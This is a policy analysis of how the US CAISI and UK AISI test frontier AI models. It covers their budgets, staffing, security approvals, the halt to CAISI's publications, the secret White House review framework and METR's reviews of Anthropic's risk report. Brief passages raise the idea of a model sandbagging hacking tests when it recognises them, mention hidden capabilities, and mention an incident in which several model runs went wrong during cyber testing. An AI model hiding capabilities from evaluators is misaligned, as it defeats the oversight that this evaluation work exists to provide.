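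When a test environment is too closed, agents tend to fail at the same early step, such as loading a missing package, and a human expert on the same machine gets stuck there too. Scores rise when staff add a few reference sites, and the transcripts show agents using those sites to read manuals rather than to find answers. Slow approvals can be another sign. If approving one new software package takes three weeks of a 30-day window, the team will stop asking for packages and test the model without them.

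## Separating the effect of rules from shortages of money, staff and authority

A three-week wait for one software package may be due to a shortage of staff in the security office rather than to a rule. Comparing CAISI with UK AISI is one way to tell these explanations apart. Both are government testing bodies that depend on developers' consent and cannot block a release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a news article from summer 2026, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If it also does better work, the extra money and staff may be enough to explain the difference, even if IT rules play no part.

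### The gap in money

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to agencies' technology. With the loan included, CAISI's budget was about one-sixth of its British counterpart's. ABC News leaves out the loan and puts the share at about one-eighth. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

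UK AISI has six times the money and three times the staff, so it has up to twice as much to spend per employee. It gives some of this money to outside researchers as grants, so the gap in the institutes' own testing capacity is probably less than sixfold.

The number of tests doesn't show a gap of that size. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while UK AISI had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one model can undergo several evaluations. Still, CAISI would not have reached 40 if it couldn't get its computers approved. If the rules hold CAISI back, they more likely make its tests slower or shallower than stop them.

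### What a larger CAISI would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A "limited" centre with $26 million a year could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models. An "equipped" centre with $84 million a year could test far more often and help the intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects.

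The think tank estimated how many people each task would take after talking to members of leading evaluation organisations. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for every post, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied this by 1.8 to cover NIST's other running costs, for a total of about $350,000 per post. For the equipped centre, the largest items are developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million) and running the tests and monitoring the field ($13.7 million). The think tank then added leaders and support staff, plus 10% for overhead. To that total it added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

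These ratios give a rough estimate of what each budget buys. For the first row, we assume that CAISI divides its current budget in the same way.

| Annual budget | People | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million (CAISI in 2026) | About 33 | $1.0 million |
| $26 million (limited) | About 57 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million (equipped) | About 185 | $5.7 million |

Computing is only about 7% of the total. The estimate bases it on staff costs rather than on how many attempts a test needs. If the equipped centre ran 40 evaluations a year, it would have about $140,000 of computing for each. That may be plenty when the developer lets evaluators query its model for free, but it could run out quickly when teams of agents work for days on hard tasks, and evaluators would then underestimate what the model can do. CAISI could accept computing power from developers, as Anthropic has offered, but the developer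 would then be paying for part of its own test.

The $84 million figure is close to UK AISI's budget, but this only weakly supports it, because the think tank checked its figures against the British institute's staffing. The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That is a poor guide to how much the United States needs, since a test of Mythos costs about the same whichever government runs it. The published breakdown has no separate line for security approvals or classified facilities, so it doesn't show how much of a bigger budget would be spent on complying with the rules.

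### What Congress has offered

For 2026, lawmakers directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. That wording caps CAISI's share without guaranteeing a minimum.

The administration's 2027 request would give CAISI much more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows its budget rising from $11 million to $28 million, while the Institute for Progress gives the request as $27 million. Either sum would pay for the limited centre. But the same request would cut funding for the laboratory programmes of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $844 million to $729 million, and the House's version would cut it slightly further.

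The Senate's version gives NIST as a whole $1.1 billion, but the committee's summary has no figure for CAISI (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Congress had not settled the funding by early December, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). Temporary funding usually continues the previous year's rates, and the technology loan covered only 2025 and 2026. CAISI therefore probably had about $10 million a year, less than in the summer.

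The Institute for Progress points out that NIST's leaders can move much of the laboratory money without waiting for Congress. Raising CAISI from $15 million to $84 million would take about 8% of what the laboratories received in 2026. CAISI's shortage of money is therefore partly the Commerce Department's choice, though laboratories already facing a 14% cut would surely object to the transfer.

Congress is also considering a permanent legal basis for the centre. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise $20 million a year through 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The Act would only permit this spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Even the full $20 million would not cover the limited centre.

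The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, telling colleagues that nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's two anonymous sources instead blame a House procedural rule that set a ceiling of $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Meanwhile, the House Science Committee gave the centre the extra duty of assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

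### Are pay and hiring rules to blame?

More money would not automatically bring more staff. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200 and total pay with bonuses normally can't exceed $250,600, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* puts the pay of senior researchers in industry at at least five times the federal cap. Recruits from AI companies may also have to sell most of their shares in technology firms, which could cost some of them more than the lost salary.

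The staff shortage is therefore partly an effect of rules, but these are personnel rules, which quicker security approval would not relax. They are also less strict than they appear, because agencies can hire AI specialists through 2028 without most of the usual ranking procedure and can use special authorities to pay senior scientists more. CAISI was able to recruit a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

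A pay cap also can't explain why CAISI had stopped advertising jobs by autumn 2026. By then, the budget or a decision higher up was more likely to be limiting hiring.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests getting around the personnel rules with a federally funded research and development center, a private organisation that works for one agency under a long-term contract and can pay closer to market rates. A small one for AI might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent examples took about 18 months to set up. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it would double five times in that period. The center would probably still need security approval for any system that held government data.

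### How Britain set up its institute

UK AISI started with money and direct access to the prime minister. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce's chair, technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", up to a total of about £145,000. The allowance more than doubled the basic salary for some senior posts. This maximum is roughly equal to the American cap of $195,200, so higher pay at the top does not obviously explain why Britain hired three times as many people. However, salaries outside government are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, which makes the same offer more attractive in London.

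The institute also has a good deal of control over its own technical systems. It wrote Inspect, its evaluation software, and the government promised it priority on national supercomputers. It decided for itself to run the cyber tests that went wrong in July 2026 on separate machines with open internet access, a choice that a civil servant on an ordinary office network could not have made.

The institute has close ties to the intelligence services. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped it rebuild its test environment after the incident. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. An evaluator with such partners can get expert advice on isolating a dangerous model, and a cautious security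 official may find the design of its test environment easier to approve.

Transformer attributes the institute's influence to these connections and its resources, and mentions no exemption from civil service or IT rules. The pay allowance is a flexible use of the pay system, and an American agency can also have separate test machines if it authorises them. None of these arrangements needed an exemption from Whitehall's rules, though one may have helped.

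### CAISI's weak position in government

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a commerce secretary can change them or close the centre. It narrowly avoided major cuts in early 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

Three people led CAISI between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head. *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* (Morris) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure and expected to name a permanent director within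 weeks. It still had not named one in November. Raman also runs all of NIST, which leaves him less time to seek funding for CAISI or press a security office for an answer.

CAISI also had little say in that summer's main decisions about releasing models. Transformer describes it as peripheral to the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline. Officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic. But the decisions resulted from a contest between people who had influence with the president, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the adviser David Sacks.

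In this case CAISI had the model and tested it, and the results apparently changed little. Faster security approval or more computing power would not have helped. CAISI did check Fable 5's improved safeguards before the model returned to the public, and Transformer cites reports that it will have a "crucial" role in the new voluntary testing standards. But Morris notes that the White House left CAISI off the list of agencies in "Gold Eagle", its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and for access to some advanced models.

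UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, so legal power doesn't explain why it has more influence. A more likely reason is that the prime minister's AI adviser is on its staff.

### Who gets credit for finding flaws

Transformer's best evidence that UK AISI does better work than CAISI comes from developers' own reports. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

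Developers decide what goes into these reports. They can't include classified findings and may leave out flaws they haven't fixed. CAISI could not publish the omitted findings itself, because the administration had told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. The two institutes may also have looked for different things. A team that measures how well a model can attack a network may produce an important result without finding any flaw in the safeguards.

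CAISI had received such credit earlier, in September 2025, when OpenAI said the centre had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take remote control of the systems the agent was using. CAISI's staff could evidently find serious flaws under the government's ordinary IT rules.

The contrast in the 2026 reports is still some evidence. Both institutes tested Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic had good reason to advertise an American government test while it was trying to repair relations with the administration. The simplest explanation is that a team three times the size of CAISI's found more. But two reports from one summer can't rule out that CAISI found as much and nobody published it.

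### What two countries can show

UK AISI shows that a government body can become a respected tester without the power to demand models. Britain also has purchasing law, security vetting and secrecy rules, so such rules don't make good testing impossible. But British officials may not apply them to UK AISI as strictly as American officials apply theirs to CAISI. If they do, shortages of money and staff are the better explanation for CAISI's weakness. If they are more lenient, the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of those shortages.

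Comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of rules, because their institutes differ in too many other ways. Britain's institute has had more stable political support, and it hasn't had to deal with a campaign by its own government against a leading developer. The institutes also have an agreement covering shared research and testing, and NIST lists a joint exercise from 2026, so British money may have contributed to some of CAISI's results.

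### Measuring the effect of rules directly

The most useful evidence would be a log, for each evaluation, of when the developer offered the model, when the team requested and received each approval, when the computing was ready, and when the first test ran.

Suppose that security approval takes 20 days and computing takes 18 days to arrange, and the team can wait for both at once. Staff would be right to say that approval took 20 days, but abolishing it would bring the test forward by only two. If the computing had been ready on day one, abolishing the approval would have saved 19 days. Complaints about red tape tend to add up the time that each approval takes, which exaggerates the effect of the rules whenever something else is also late.

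The log should also separate the time an official spends working on a request from the time the request waits in a queue. If a request to approve a software package waits 18 days for a two-day check, a second reviewer would help more than a shorter form, but if the check itself takes 18 days, the rule is causing the delay.

Logs don't record the tests that staff never proposed because they expected a refusal. A survey could find some of these by asking evaluators which tests they gave up on and why, before showing them a list of possible causes. It should include former evaluators. But staff notice a form they have to fill in more readily than a colleague the agency never hired, so a survey alone would probably overstate the rules' effect.

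Auditors can check such accounts against nonpublic records. The America First Policy Institute has proposed that GAO survey agencies about the laws and regulations that slow the purchase and adoption of AI. That survey would mostly find delays to office tools, so GAO would need to ask separately about test systems, unreleased models and evaluation software. GAO's 2024 review of FedRAMP ran into a lack of cost data, so agencies would have to start keeping the logs before an audit could use them.

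A change in funding would provide another test. If Congress gives CAISI the $28 million and leaves the rules unchanged, the centre can hire more people and buy more computing. If its tests then became deeper and faster, that would suggest money had been the main limit. If the new staff spent their first six months waiting for an approved machine, that would be strong evidence that the rules were holding the work back. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could test the effect of changing the rules while funding stays the same, by waiving a security requirement for one laboratory's test system but keeping it for a similar laboratory with the same budget.

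## Reporting results and keeping the evaluator independent

More money and faster approvals would help CAISI run better tests, but other officials could still decide whether anyone outside the government reads the results. Whether such a tester counts as "independent" is hard to settle in general. It is easier to ask five narrower questions about a particular test:

- Who grants access to the model, and who can end it?
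- Who chooses the tests?
- Whose computers run them?
- Who may publish the results?
- Who can challenge them?

An evaluator who could soon lose access to a model has a reason to be lenient. A developer that helps choose the tests can steer them away from its model's weaknesses, and one that owns the computers they run on may see the test questions. A superior who controls publication can withhold an embarrassing result. Even when everyone is honest, mistakes can go uncorrected if nobody can challenge the result.

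| | CAISI | UK AISI | The NSA's designation process | The NNSA's tests of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer decides, except for public weights | The developer decides, if the White House doesn't object | The developer decides for unreleased models | Anthropic granted it; the NNSA paused its Anthropic work in March 2026 |
| Choice of tests | CAISI | The institute | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, in secret | NNSA specialists |
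| Computers | Commercial cloud services, including CAISI's own cloud servers | Probably the developer's for the model and the institute's for the test environment | Not public | A Top Secret environment, through Amazon Web Services |
| Publication | CAISI, when the administration allows it | The institute, probably within confidentiality terms agreed with developers | The NSA director decides when to share an assessment | Secrecy rules cover the findings; Anthropic published scores for its classifier |
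| Challenge | Anyone can repeat much of a published test of public weights | Developers and researchers can dispute published work | Nobody has a right to under the executive order | Only people with the right clearance can see enough to try |

CAISI's independence depends a good deal on which model it is testing. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and never sent a question to the Chinese developer's service. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For the American models in the same report, it sent questions through cloud services. It ran the capability tests on three of these models with their outer safeguards switched off. The public versions don't allow this, so the developers presumably had to cooperate. The refusals trained into the models stayed on, so the scores may understate what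 the models can do.

The best evidence of UK AISI's independence is that it publishes bad news. Its August 2026 report on the Mythos 5 incident, for example, embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute. Four weeks later, Anthropic refused to provide Mythos 5.1. The refusal looks like punishment, but press reports attributed it to a White House request.

The institute published a further, independent report on the incident in October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examined the nine Mythos 5 runs that had gone wrong. Readers could compare the two accounts, but they cannot do the same for the NNSA's tests because the findings are still secret.

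### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of that work the public sees.

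Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praises the NSA's expertise and asks only that CAISI keep working alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". Budd argues that open findings help researchers outside the government, and notes that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn businesses about security flaws in the company's models.

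CAISI published again that summer. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the release date as 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. The document is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody edited the text in between. It isn't public whether anyone outside CAISI reviewed the report during those nine days.

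That seems to have been the only new assessment. On 24 November GLM-5.2 was still the only item under "News and Updates" on NIST's page for the centre, and ABC News reported that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST did publish its draft guidance on measuring uplift in November, so the halt apparently covers findings about particular models but not general methods. If the pause was meant to last only while officials implemented the order, it should have ended in August, when they finished the testing framework.

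The public may have lost less than this suggests. The two earlier CAISI reports that Budd cites, from September 2025 and May 2026, were also about Chinese models and came seven months apart. But the public did lose CAISI's findings on Fable 5's safeguards, which are known only through Anthropic.

The GLM-5.2 report does include results for American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack, Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI was able to publish the hacking scores of leading American models in July, in a report that showed those models well ahead of a Chinese rival.

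Officials could publish selectively, releasing results that flatter American companies and holding back the rest. This would be harder to notice than publishing nothing, and the overall picture could be misleading even if every published number were correct. There is no public evidence that anyone altered CAISI's findings or chose among them in this way. To rule out selective publication, an outsider would need a list of all the tests CAISI completed, including the unpublished ones.

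The reported request that CAISI's staff answer informally to a White House office adds to this worry. According to ABC News, some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could run more tests but publish fewer results. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. The halt makes that criticism harder to answer, because published test results would be the obvious reply.

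### The framework the White House kept secret

The framework completed in August sets the terms on which developers offer unreleased models to the government. It could settle several of the five questions for the NSA's process, but it was still secret in early December.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over presidential power, requested records about the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Allen (2026) says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wanted the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. The group sued on 1 September.

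The government soon released 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all the useful text was blacked out. The pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework itself, the list of "trusted partners", the legal authority, and the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group that month. In a letter of 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found. The letter's index, summarised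 in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), describes the records without revealing their contents.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Main grounds for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges such as those for internal deliberation |
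| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | The same privileges |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The index lists the framework at seven pages, which is too short for a set of cyber tests, so it probably contains terms of participation and leaves the benchmark to other documents. If so, officials could publish much of it without exposing any test questions. The Act requires agencies to release whatever parts they can reasonably separate from the secret ones, and the government says no part can be separated. This claim is hard to believe of, say, a paragraph on how a developer applies, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

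Officials were telling companies which partners could have early access five weeks before the framework existed in its July form, so the early choices of partner, at least, can't have followed the finished rules. One of the 28 messages is a letter from the Commerce Department, possibly the one of 26 June in which Secretary Lutnick let approved organisations return to Mythos 5.

The government pointed to a single record for the legal authority, a draft of the order dated nine days before Trump signed it. Allen writes that the administration set up the process without "legal authority of any kind" and is now choosing which companies can release their products. Allen's claim about legal authority is too strong for a voluntary scheme, because an agency needs no special statute to accept an invitation to test a model, though it would need one to forbid a release. The distinction matters because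 VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but the report doesn't say how officials did so or whether the companies could have refused.

Officials have a better case for withholding the list of partners. They say they drew it from confidential customer lists, and a published list of power companies and banks with early access to a hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. This justifies hiding the names, but not the criteria for choosing the partners. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption, as well as mistakes that more openness would catch.

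### Secret questions and secret standards

Most critics don't want the government to publish its test questions. Tillipman expects developers to game a benchmark almost immediately if the government publishes the prompts, attack methods or detailed scoring rules. Published threat scenarios could also show attackers where to look. She objects to officials also withholding the standard (the capability level at which a model becomes "covered") and the reasons for each decision.

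CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows why private test questions are useful. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI compared it with American models on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of bug-fixing, and on PortBench, its own private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
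| PortBench (private) | 42% | 61% | 78% |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. On PortBench, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, a model older than the two Z.ai had named. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on the public problems or similar ones, which could explain the wider gap on the private test. The wider gap doesn't prove this, because the tests measure different skills and high scores on the public test leave less room for models to differ. But an evaluator with only the public test would have judged GLM-5.2 more favorably.

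Outsiders can't check PortBench for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models. CAISI reduces this problem by publishing what each private test measures, how it scores the answers and how uncertain the results are. It also reports the settings it used and notes that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A developer that disagrees can at least say which choice it objects to. The NSA could describe its benchmark in much the same way.

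A public standard for cyber capability might cover any model that can take over a well-defended company network of a given size, without human help, in more than half of its attempts. A developer could then estimate whether its next model would qualify, and a court could review whether the NSA had applied the rule consistently. Neither would need to know the layout of the test network. Under the current order, a developer has no right to see its assessment and no means of appeal, even though the designation could affect its sales if agencies come to treat it as a risk label.

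The case for keeping the test questions secret is much stronger than the case for keeping the threshold secret. Officials could argue that a public threshold shows foreign governments what the United States considers dangerous, and lets developers tune a model to score just below it. But a general standard would tell China little that it couldn't guess. Tuning is a more serious risk, because a developer might train a model to do badly at hacking when it recognises a test, or give evaluators poor tools. However, the developer wouldn't know the questions, and evaluators can use their own tools and compare how well the model hacks with how well it does ordinary programming.

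The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. Even careful evaluators can miss a problem, as CAISI did with its network rules for SWE-bench until it read other evaluators' transcripts.

The NSA also has interests of its own. It uses frontier models to look for weaknesses in networks, and a designation gives the government up to 30 days of early access, so the agency has some reason to set the threshold low. The order requires the director to consult three other officials, who could object to a bad decision but may not have the staff to rerun the tests.

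### Two proposals for an outside check

Tillipman proposes dividing the work. CAISI would publish a common method and standard, accredited outside assessors would do much of the testing, and the NSA would put classified threat details in a confidential annex. Spreading out the testing also addresses a concern about her plan, that a single institution holding every unreleased model would tempt thieves and companies seeking influence.

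The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the benchmark classified and adding a second assessment. The Pentagon would name existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, filling one of the gaps the lawsuit exposed.

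| Limit | Tillipman's plan | The Federation's plan |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's consent | Stays | Stays |
| Security approval for test systems | Probably stays for tests done on an agency's behalf | Stays, though the centres already have secure facilities |
| Clearances and classified networks | Needed only for the annex | Needed for the whole benchmark |
| The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic | Need not affect assessors who work for civilian agencies | Probably applies unless the Pentagon grants an exception |
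| Federal pay and hiring rules | Stay at CAISI, but don't bind private assessors | Don't bind the centres |
| The secret standard | Goes, except for the annex | Stays |
| The NSA judging by its own standard | Goes | Stays, with a technical check |

The Federation's plan would be quicker to set up because the centres already have contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the plan, accepts that using an extra assessor takes more time. With only 30 days available, the assessor would probably have to work in parallel with the NSA.

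A bigger difficulty is that the centres are independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon. Liu names, for example, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which works mainly for the NSA. Its scientists might find plenty of technical errors and still hesitate to tell their main customer that the threshold was in the wrong place. Another problem is that the surviving designation of Anthropic covers Claude in Pentagon systems that contractors run, so a Pentagon centre could be barred from testing one of the models most likely to need a second opinion.

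Tillipman's plan would open more of the process to outsiders, but the assessors' independence would depend largely on who pays them. In FedRAMP, the cloud company hires its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to keep the company happy. An agency could choose and pay the assessor instead, though that would bring back purchasing rules. The plan also relies on CAISI, which Tillipman admits lacks money and a basis in law. An administration that stops CAISI from publishing its results could also stop it from publishing a standard.

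The confidential annex could also defeat the purpose if officials put the threshold there, because the public part would then contain only general principles and the NSA would be back in control. Developers could check for this by trying to work out from the public text alone whether their next model is likely to be covered.

The two plans could be combined, with research centres running the classified part and private assessors running the rest under CAISI's public method. Neither plan would give an evaluator access to a model that its developer refused to hand over, or get Congress to pay for more staff.

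### What METR could see

Private reviewers show how much independence is possible without most of the government's IT rules. METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on quite different terms.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic didn't intend. The case consists of eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review of the text.

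Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too reassured, and still can't see those examples.

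METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) had better terms. Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

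Criticism has also changed Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them.

METR's October review looks weak when judged by the five questions. Anthropic granted the access, wrote the document under review and held a veto, and METR ran no tests of its own. Yet the public learned more from it about the reviewers' doubts than CAISI has published about any American model since June. That was possible because Anthropic chose not to use its veto, and it could choose otherwise next time. If a company vetoed a review, the public might never learn that the review had taken place, and a reviewer who knows about the veto may soften a sentence before anyone asks. Some companies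 may also decline to take part, though four agreed to the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR also couldn't replace government testers where secrets are involved. But CAISI could get the same right METR has to disclose that something is missing. Once each tested model was public, CAISI could publish the model's name, the test dates, the state of the safeguards and a sentence on whether anyone had withheld important findings. This would require a clause in its agreements with developers and permission from the administration, but no new computer system or additional clearances.
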